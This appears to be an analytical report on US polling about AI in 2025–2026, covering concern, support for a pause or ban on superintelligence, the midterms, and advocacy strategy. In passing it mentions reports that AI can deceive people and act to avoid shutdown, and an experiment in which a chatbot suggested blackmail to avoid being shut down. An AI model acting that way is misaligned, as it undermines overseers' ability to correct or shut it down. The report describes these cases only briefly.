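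Most users don't report bad experiences. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. The University of South Carolina found that 80% of users felt more productive, up 20 points in a year, but negative views of AI rose in the same survey. People can evidently find a tool useful and still think it is bad for the country.

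Chatbot use is a more promising explanation for young adults. They use chatbots more than anyone else, and McClain and Park note that they are just as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. Among all adults, those who see a benefit to their creativity outnumber those who see harm by about two to one. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for every essay and feels her writing getting worse has a complaint about AI that a person who doesn't use chatbots can't have. This is an everyday harm, so to the extent that chatbot use soured young people on AI, it supports the everyday explanation.

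### Distrust and economic gloom

Distrust of technology companies was high, but there's little sign that it grew. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly was 59% in both 2024 and 2026. Steady distrust can't by itself explain a change in concern, but it could explain why Americans were so negative about AI to begin with, and it could have made them react more strongly to bad news.

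In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's effects. The researchers suggest that better-off people trust institutions more and see AI as part of a system that works for them, while everyone else sees it as one more pressure on their lives. That's plausible, but people on low incomes might also worry more because they have less to fall back on if they lose their jobs, whatever they think of institutions.

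General gloom about the economy is easy to confuse with worry about AI, because someone who expects a bad year may give a gloomier answer to any question about the future. The timing fits this explanation in the winter, since American consumers lost a lot of confidence between December 2024 and the spring, when Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It fits less well afterward, because confidence partly recovered in June, when YouGov's negative share reached 47%.

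The two kinds of pessimism may be hard to distinguish among students. In the Seismic survey, 60% of students worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. A student who couldn't find a job in 2025 may have blamed AI whether or not it was the reason.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Most of these explanations predict a higher number in June than in December, so national totals can't distinguish them. Repeated interviews with the same people could, because the explanations make different predictions about who changed and in what order.

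| Possible cause | What repeated interviews should show |
|---|---|
| Extinction warnings | Fear of extinction rises before general pessimism, mainly in people who have heard the warnings |
| Job warnings | Expected job losses rise before general pessimism |
| Party politics | Democrats turn negative soon after January 2025 and Republicans turn positive, at every age |
| Personal use | People who start using AI change differently from similar people who don't |
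| Distrust of companies | People who already distrusted them turn negative faster after the same news |
| Economic gloom | People who lose confidence in the economy become gloomier about AI and about unrelated subjects too |

Even this would leave a problem with measuring the effect of the warnings, because someone who already dislikes AI is more likely to pick up a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers could get around this by paying a randomly chosen half of the group to read it, or by comparing people interviewed just before and just after a big story broke. Civiqs was polling when the Raines sued, and asking the same questions for another two weeks would have made a decent test.

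Electricity prices rose much more in some states than in others, while Americans everywhere could hear the same warnings about extinction. If higher bills turned people against AI, opinion of it should have worsened most where bills rose most.

Pew may already have some of the data needed to answer this. Its panel members take surveys regularly, so some of them probably answered the question about concern and excitement in both 2024 and 2025. Comparing their answers would show whether the young adults who became concerned were mostly Democrats, new ChatGPT users or people who already expected AI to take jobs. It wouldn't show whether an extinction warning had changed their minds unless Pew had also asked which warnings they had heard.

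## Whether unease became support for limits on superintelligence

Most Americans supported limits on advanced AI in 2025, but most already had in 2023, so the unease of 2025 did not create that support. How strict a limit people chose depended heavily on the alternatives offered. About four in five favored safety rules and about two-thirds agreed to a pause, but only about one in five chose a ban on more powerful AI when safety rules were also an option. In the 2026 midterms, many voters could vote against a candidate for supporting data centers, but few could vote on superintelligence.

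### Three demands that polls blur

Regulation lets companies keep building more powerful AI as long as they follow rules, such as testing each model before release. A pause stops them until they or the government meet some condition, and a ban stops them permanently.

Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, wants companies to test AI as thoroughly as drugs. She would also accept waiting several years for scientists to work out how to control superintelligence, but she wouldn't want it banned forever, because it might cure her mother's dementia. One pollster counts her as supporting regulation, and another counts her as supporting a pause. A third asks whether companies should build superintelligence only once it is safe, or never, and includes her in the same total as people who want a permanent ban.

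The labels given to policy options add to the confusion. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favors regulation, offers people a "ban" on AI more powerful than today's. But the full wording describes a pause, because it makes such systems illegal only "for the time being", until research proves them safe.

### The Future of Life Institute survey

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commissioned a survey about superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. It also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it. Only 5%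 wanted development "as quickly as possible".

The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reports that 30% of the 2,000 adults chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would wait for proof of safety. For "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals, 17% chose "never" and 40% would wait for proof. The survey is good evidence that most people want caution, but fewer than a third of respondents wanted a permanent ban on even the most powerful systems.

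The institute describes the 5% as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what companies were doing. Including that answer raises support for carrying on with superhuman AI to 16%. Another 16% gave answers that the firm classed as ambiguous.

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that listed abilities from scientific discovery to outmaneuvering human organizations. It ended fairly, with a note that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. But it also included the claim that many researchers believe expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, and it left out researchers who expect slower change. Waiting for proof of safety sounds much more sensible if AI could advance that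 fast.

People also rated about two dozen possible benefits and risks, including human extinction. If the questions followed the order of the firm's report, they did this before saying how development should proceed. The 64% would then show what people thought after considering that list. This is useful to know before a public debate, but it may differ from what they thought beforehand.

The institute emphasizes that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone alarmed by reports of such behavior would score higher for that reason, so part of the link between scores and opposition comes from the quiz's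 design. When people rated their own knowledge of AI, opponents of superhuman AI were more likely than average to report little or none.

Some respondents also seem to have agreed with nearly everything. Among the lowest scorers, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

The institute had a stake in the results, which it published three days before its public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But two months earlier, a poll that Verasight ran and paid for itself had found similar support for a pause.

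### How the alternatives change the answer

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of adults in that poll favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no counterargument. The pause would end once stronger regulations were in place, not once the AI was shown to be safe. Congress could meet that condition with a single law, so the 67% probably includes many people who mainly want regulation.

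Support for AI rules doesn't necessarily fall when a survey mentions a drawback. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of people wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% put speed ahead of such rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. But the survey was vague about the slowdown and didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Someone whose bank details had been stolen might want data security and have no opinion on superintelligence.

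In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both safety rules and an American lead. Regulation fits those goals much better than a ban, which would give up the lead unless other countries stopped too.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation goes furthest in making respondents consider objections. It briefs them on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it, reviewed by experts on each side, before asking for a decision. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 1,202 adults surveyed between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Of these, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, and 78% favored government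 audits of programs already in use.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 69% of respondents found it convincing that bureaucrats could insert their own bias into the proposed tests. But 84% found it convincing that caution is worth some lost innovation, so at least 53% found both arguments convincing. Most still supported testing. Support for regulation therefore held up after people heard objections, which a simple agree-or-disagree question could not have shown. But the proposals covered loan decisions, deepfakes and autonomous weapons, not superintelligence, so the results don't show how much support a pause or a ban would have after people heard arguments on both sides.

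The clearest wording effect comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, because the same 1,007 likely voters answered every version.

| What voters could choose or agree with | Share for stopping more powerful AI | Share for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% agree | 8% disagree |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
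| A temporary ban, or mandatory safety rules | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could use this poll to claim that 82%, 63% or 21% of voters want to stop more powerful AI. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with the first statement and then chosen safety rules over the ban. Those two answers may be consistent, because the rules in the poll required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. Many voters may have thought the rules would achieve the same thing as the ban with less disruption.

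The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the same pattern for data centers, with 57% supporting a ban on a local data center if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% if the alternative came with safeguards.

Other polls fit this preference for caution over prohibition. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development, though they disagreed about who should regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

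### Support before 2025

Majorities already favored a pause in April 2023. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor, and its report compares that figure with YouGov's polls from the same spring.

| Pollster | Date | Pause on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023 | Some kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
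| Verasight | July–August 2025 | AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | Advanced AI, until proven safe | 64% | – |

Support looks slightly higher in 2025. It may have grown, but question wording could also explain the increase, because the two pollsters' results in 2023 differed by as much as YouGov's highest figure and Verasight's. Rethink Priorities thinks its figure was lower because its question was more neutral, mentioning that other technology leaders opposed the pause. That can't be the whole reason, since 60% of respondents were still in favor when one version of YouGov's question included an opposing view.

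Opposition to superintelligence itself wasn't new either. In an AI Policy Institute poll, apparently also from 2023, 63% favored preventing it, almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's 64% two years later. The questions differed, but the press was already covering the idea by October 2023, when Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* discussed a Vox article about Americans rejecting AI smarter than humans.

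Support for regulation may have come before the public's unease. In November 2022, a Harris-MITRE poll cited by Rethink Priorities found that 82% of adults would support government regulation of AI. A month later, Pew Research Center found that only 38% were more concerned than excited about AI, so people evidently don't need to be very worried about a technology to want rules for it.

Support for a specific regulator was lower. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55% favored an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 41% opposed it. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. Either opinion shifted quickly that spring or the two polls reached different kinds of people.

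The 2023 polls on a pause came just after the open letter, in the same year that Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points. Unease may therefore have helped create support for a pause, but if so, it was mostly unease from 2023.

### The same questions before and after 2025

The AI Policy Institute comes closest to testing whether support for a ban grew. It offered respondents nearly the same three choices on January 19–21, 2025 (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025), and again in June 2026.

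| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% unsure | 63% to 17%, 19% unsure |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety rules | 20% to 58%, 22% unsure | 21% to 66%, 13% unsure |
| Mandatory safety rules or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% unsure | 78% to 8%, 14% unsure |

The share preferring a ban to no regulation rose by 15 points, far more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points. But nearly all of that rise was matched by a fall in the share who were unsure, while the share choosing no regulation hardly changed. Among people who made a choice, support for the ban rose from 73% to 79%, a change about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The unsure share may have fallen partly because the 2026 poll covered only likely voters, who tend to have firmer political opinions.

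When people could choose safety rules instead, support for the ban rose by just 1 point from January 2025. This is the best evidence that the unease of 2025 did not turn into a demand to stop AI. The comparison starts soon after YouGov recorded its lowest share of Americans expecting AI to harm society, so a rise should have been easy to find.

The wording of the safety rules changed slightly. The 2025 version required a government board to certify each model before release, while the 2026 version left out the board and added protection against AI evading human control. Leaving out the board should have made a ban look more attractive, and adding the protection should have made it look less necessary. It's hard to know which change mattered more.

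The total stayed flat, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Between the two polls, the share choosing a ban over safety rules rose from 16% to 26% among Democrats and fell from 25% to 18% among Republicans. Each party's sample is small, so the exact changes are uncertain, but general concern about AI shifted in the same direction within each party. The January poll spanned Trump's inauguration, and Democrats may since have lost faith that the government would enforce safety rules under him.

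Two other pollsters repeated questions about regulation. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation found that support for testing AI before use went from 81% to 79%, support for audits from 77% to 78%, and support for making companies disclose their training data from 72% to 74%. These changes are too small to mean much. Support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. The treaty was the proposal closest to a catastrophic risk, so support for it should have risen if fear of catastrophe was driving people toward stricter limits.

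Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose slightly, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Among those with an opinion, it rose by only about 3 points, from 82% to 85%. People's answers also depend on what the government is doing, so someone who wanted the same rules in both years might have become dissatisfied because AI had advanced and Congress hadn't acted.

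### Which worries lie behind the support

People who support limits seem to have both catastrophic and everyday harms in mind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 AP-NORC poll about goals for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly.

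The Future of Life Institute's summary lists extinction and "replacement" among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, but the ratings were too close together to support much of a ranking. In Bryson Gillette's results, 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 65% said the same of concentrated power, and 61% of changes to human society and values. For expert-level AI, 61% chose mass unemployment. Another 23% rated extinction a *bad* reason, perhaps because they thought it was too unlikely to count or because the question confused them.

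Fear of extinction may matter more for a pause than for ordinary regulation. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, support for a pause was higher among people who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely, worried more about AI, or expected it to do more harm than good. Worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction were less reliably linked to support for an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration. This makes sense, since someone worried about biased loan decisions could favor drug-style testing but find stopping research excessive. But these are correlations, and a general dislike of AI could explain them.

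Concrete harms also produced stronger reactions in the Maryland survey. One argument for testing was based on a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and 47% found it very convincing. Another was about the risk of harm to millions of people in ways nobody could yet anticipate, and 39% found it very convincing. The shares who found the arguments at least somewhat convincing were almost equal, at 84% and 83%.

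### Data centers in the midterm elections

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. AI companies had spent heavily through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First, an American group that favors AI regulation (not the British polling firm of the same name), called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

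The most prominent loser was Darlene Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who received $4.5 million in AI money. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than the cost of living. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were rated boosters.

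That count is weaker evidence than it seems. If 13 in every 15 Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, then the same proportion of losing Republicans would have been boosters even if no voter cared about AI. Republicans also did badly overall. Similarly, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by industry super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But those figures combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, and groups that mostly back Republicans in close races will lose most of them in a good year for Democrats.

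Even if some Republicans did lose their seats because of AI, the issue was data centers and the cost of living. In Newsweek's ratings, the two parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers. Voters angry about a data center could therefore choose a Democrat and expect a difference, but those who feared superintelligence usually had no such choice.

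### A bill to ban superintelligence

One proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, did concern superintelligence itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The idea therefore reached Congress only two months before the election, long after polls first showed majorities against superintelligence.

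The bill includes all three demands. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency writes safety rules, and then regulate companies under those rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

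The ban would also cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call a system that only matches humans "human-level AI". On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model its president thought might already count as artificial general intelligence, so the ban could arguably apply to a product already on sale. People who oppose a hypothetical machine smarter than everyone might feel differently about losing a tool they use at work.

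Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the poll on September 10, but the lawmakers didn't unveil the bill until September 23, so those voters were judging an outline. The 68% also covers both a temporary pause and a permanent ban. It is close to the 67% that Verasight found for a pause alone in 2025, and is no evidence that a ban alone would get as much support.

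Politicians and advocates were more cautious than those voters. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump had told the United Nations that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Democratic representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on such risks, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

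There was little sign of a popular campaign for the bill itself in its first weeks. A Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, created on September 10, had 271 signatures by about mid-month. This is weak evidence about demand, because one person started the petition and signature counts depend mostly on how widely people share it. But answering a pollster takes far less commitment than contacting Congress, so a poll can find a large majority even when very few people do anything.

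Trump also announced that he would start calling AI "superintelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. If others do the same, pollsters will have trouble using the word to track opinion over time, because a voter who opposes superintelligence in 2027 could mean either a machine that outthinks humanity or a chatbot like ChatGPT.

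## Whether advocates deliberately combined extinction with jobs, children and energy

Some advocates deliberately combined warnings about extinction with more familiar grievances, and a few published their reasons. But nearly all the evidence dates from the autumn of 2025 or later, after the national rise in pessimism about AI had ended. Before 2026, these advocates mostly wrote about jobs and children. They took up electricity later, after local campaigners had done so on their own.

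### Three tests

Critics accuse people who fear extinction of borrowing other people's grievances to build support for their own cause. For a campaign to show that this changed opinion in 2025, three things have to be true:

- The same group warned about both catastrophic risk and everyday harms.
- Something on the record shows that it raised the everyday harms to win support for limiting catastrophic risk.
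- It did so early enough to affect opinion that year.

Suppose a group that fears superintelligence runs an advertisement about electricity bills, and Dana, the bookkeeper, signs its petition. We can't tell from the advertisement why the group chose that subject. Its staff might resent high bills as much as she does, or they might have chosen it because a pollster told them it would get signatures. To find out, we need a record of their reasons, such as a strategy paper, a funding application or an interview.

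The national rise in concern was over by the end of June 2025, so campaigns that began later could not have caused it. A campaign that began in the autumn could at most have influenced young adults, who kept turning against AI into 2026.

### The strategy on paper

Trippenbach and colleagues set out the most detailed plan in a paper dated November 10, 2025. They argue that extinction warnings don't mobilize the public, and that communicators should engage people on harms close to home, then turn that engagement into reforms broad enough to cover every AI risk, "including existential ones".

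The paper argues that most people see AI as part of a tangle of social, technological and economic pressures that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem. It calls this tangle a "grievance complex". A campaigner can therefore start with someone's worries about work or children and then bring in AI.

The paper also cites research on "issue bundling", in which different but related worries add up to a broad demand for new policy. Its example is the environment, a category that came to include subjects as different as air quality, biodiversity and energy security. In this sense, the public does the bundling, not campaigners. But Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect it to happen automatically with AI. They want campaigners to present each familiar harm as "evidence of the need for systemic AI governance".

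The researchers use teenage suicide to show how this could work. In their example, parents demand action on chatbots, and legislators respond by requiring safety tests before release and independent audits, and by making companies legally liable. The same rules could then apply to systems that might escape human control, an effect the researchers call "spillover".

They also concentrated on two of the twenty groups in their five-country survey, both of which seemed easy to mobilize. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, worry less about their own jobs than about society and tend to distrust AI developers.

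There is little doubt about the motive, since the researchers count themselves in a footnote among the people whom "early warnings of mortal danger" moved to act. But the paper is advice, and it came out more than four months after YouGov's June poll. It also has little to do with energy, which the researchers didn't test as a theme.

Social Change Lab, the British organization that later ran the trial of eleven arguments, gave similar advice in a June 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence. *Where is the AI safety movement?* urged a future movement to connect wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms with insiders' warnings about existential risk. It also complained that no such movement existed and that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". The lab's call for these connections suggests that advocates were not already making them on a large scale.

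In its Manifund funding application, the lab was more explicit about using message tests. It asked for $52,750 to identify at least three to five concerns, and ways of presenting them, that made people more willing to act, and then to advise at least two major advocacy groups and brief at least five major funders. Its examples of harms to test were job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. They didn't include environmental harm, which later performed best in the tests.

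### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute publicly combined several worries in 2025. Its October 22 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The preamble lists concerns about "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first, then losses of freedom, dignity and control, then national security, and finally "even potential human extinction".

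The Future of Life Institute made one demand and gave many reasons for it. In contrast, the Center for AI Safety had kept its 2023 extinction statement to 22 words and named only one danger from AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that listing many possible interventions "dilutes the message", Columbia Journalism Review reported, though he was talking about policies, not harms.

The longer list may have helped attract a wider range of people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and more than 71,000 people have now signed. Signatories gave different reasons in the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which the institute's website dates to March 2026. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI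 needs to "groom our kids", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited a significant chance of human extinction.

Still, the statement is weak evidence that its organizers deliberately combined extinction with everyday worries. A machine that outperforms people at nearly everything would presumably also take their jobs, so anyone who fears superintelligence has good reason to list both dangers. The preamble refers to humans becoming economically obsolete in the future, not to current layoffs, and it doesn't mention children or electricity. The statement also appeared nearly four months too late to explain the national rise.

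### The institute's campaigns in 2026

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) presents the campaign as a response to lost jobs and harm to children and families. It quotes several supporters, including Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer. The announcement calls for human control of AI but never mentions extinction. It comes closest in a standard note at the end, which says the institute works to avoid "extreme large-scale risks".

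Leaving extinction out is different from listing it beside other worries. Anyone who signed the October statement could see that it was about superintelligence, but an Iowan who saw only an advertisement about the hands that "built America" would probably not have guessed that its sponsor had spent years warning about human extinction.

This is closer to what critics object to, but the motive is less well documented. According to the announcement, the campaign aimed to rally support for regulating AI. Judging by the institute's other work, fear of catastrophe was probably one reason for the campaign. But the institute has also worked on everyday harms. In March 2026, it partnered with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counselors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

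That month, the institute also announced a declaration of 33 principles. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The president of the institute that announced the declaration accused AI companies of harming children, threatening jobs and concentrating power, so the declaration combined several grievances.

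The coalition was organized deliberately. Participants told The Verge that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them to the meeting that led to the declaration. But polling on the principles suggests that the institute didn't need child safety to make human control popular. More people agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (83%) than that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to it (77%).

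### Campaigners who explained their motives

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that extinction is his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to seek out people with other worries, including those about their children or data centers.

Sherman stated the purpose clearly, but he doesn't speak for the whole field. The Center for AI Safety had hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because of a clip in which he talked about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all.

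Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American advocacy group, believed that fears of extinction and everyday worries about AI belonged together. He told Transformer that the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he called "symptoms" of a small set of unaccountable billionaires gaining enormous power. In his view, people who fear extinction are fighting the same problem from another angle. He also saw a strategic need for an alliance because he thought AI safety advocates couldn't match the industry's power without allies.

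The origins of Humans First have caused more suspicion. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article, says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising where they worked. If so, critics can fairly complain that the group should have disclosed the connection. The article's larger claim, that Humans First is a vehicle for censorship, rests mostly on the identity of the founders' employer and its donors. The Dossier dates the incorporation to "several months" before the article, which also describes events of 2026, so the group probably didn't exist in the first half of 2025.

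Humans in Control, a separate group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, says in its published strategy that its programs "connect present-day harms", such as child safety issues, job loss and surveillance, to catastrophic risks. It also discusses data centers. Its long-term goal is an international agreement that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans could control it. The group worries that its volunteers might campaign for policies that don't reduce the risks it cares about, and plans to manage this partly through training.

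This is the best-documented case of a group linking everyday grievances about jobs, children and energy to catastrophic risk. But the group doesn't seem to hide its purpose from the people it recruits, since one of its three ground rules is "We should not build AI we cannot control".

### The London march and Sanders's moratorium

A coalition can also combine causes when its members have different concerns. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of dangerous AI, marched through London with Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used, and Mad Youth Organise says it is "fighting the corporations getting rich while we get sick".

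In *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK describes hearing marchers talk about their livelihoods, data centers' use of energy and water, and a loss of control. By loss of control, she means that AI was appearing in workplaces and schools before anyone had asked people whether they wanted it. She never mentions human extinction or machines escaping their makers' control.

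When a passerby asked about her biggest fears, she thought of warfare and surveillance but began with "something more tangible", the data centers. Message testers also recommend starting with tangible concerns, but she seems to have done so because data centers were easier to explain to a stranger.

Her account shows that the march brought several causes together, but it doesn't explain why PauseAI wanted these partners. The march was also small. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* puts attendance at about 300, although she wrote that thousands took part.

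Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. Companies need data centers to build more powerful AI, so a researcher who fears superintelligence can support a moratorium alongside a family with a rising electricity bill, even if neither cares much about the other's reason.

Sanders has raised both everyday and catastrophic harms. He endorsed a local candidate in New Mexico who campaigned against a $165 billion data center. He also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. In February 2026, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at the offices of their Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

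But he had called for the moratorium two months before that meeting. Transformer connects his interest in AI to his long-standing opposition to unaccountable billionaires, and that opposition is a more natural explanation for his call than a plan to use electricity bills against superintelligence. He could also have opposed AI companies for economic reasons before he came to fear superintelligence, which is the reverse of the order critics assume.

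### Groups that kept extinction in front

Several of the best-known groups did not switch to everyday harms. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, kept warning about extinction but worked with popular YouTube creators to deliver the message. One of the videos was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million.

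Yudkowsky and Soares also turned to the general public after years of treating mass persuasion as a distraction, but they did so with a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Ladish talked to strangers in bars and airports, he had the most success telling them, "I think we might all die."

These communicators still adjusted their messages to get attention. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. The new title was more alarming, but it made the danger sound more extreme, not more familiar.

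The training program where Ladish and Spartz spoke took a broader approach. Experienced creators had to devote 60% of their content for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted, as did videos about catastrophe. The people funding and training communicators evidently had no single rule about which topic to put first.

### Advice and action

The Alliance for Secure AI, which launched in June 2025, is the best candidate for a campaign that started early enough. Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI* says the group began with a six-figure advertising campaign about advanced AI, with different messages for different political audiences. The group has also criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, and in March 2026 it launched a website that tracks job losses.

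But giving Republicans and Democrats different messages isn't the same as tying extinction to jobs or children. The June campaign was also too small to have had much effect on YouGov's poll that month, since its six-figure budget came to less than half a cent for each American adult.

The table separates advice about combining the causes from campaigns that did it.

| Example | Date | Advice or campaign | Everyday harms | Evidence that the aim was to limit catastrophic risk |
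|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab's essay | June 2025 | Advice | Biased algorithms, lost jobs | Partial: it wanted a broad AI safety movement |
| Alliance for Secure AI | From June 2025 | Campaign | Children, later jobs | Little |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Campaign | Jobs, freedoms | Open: it demanded limits on superintelligence |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | November 2025 | Advice | Jobs, children, mental health | Explicit |
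| Sanders's moratorium | December 2025 | Campaign | Data centers, jobs | Little |
| Protect What's Human | February 2026 | Campaign | Jobs, children | Inferred from the institute's other work |
| London march | February 2026 | Campaign | Energy, jobs | Little |
| Humans in Control | From January 2026 | Campaign | Jobs, children, data centers | Explicit |

None of these examples meets all three tests. The two from June 2025 lack a clear record of the motive, and one of them was only an essay. Explicit statements of motive came later. The table can't rule out private discussions in early 2025, but a campaign large enough to change national opinion should have left public evidence.

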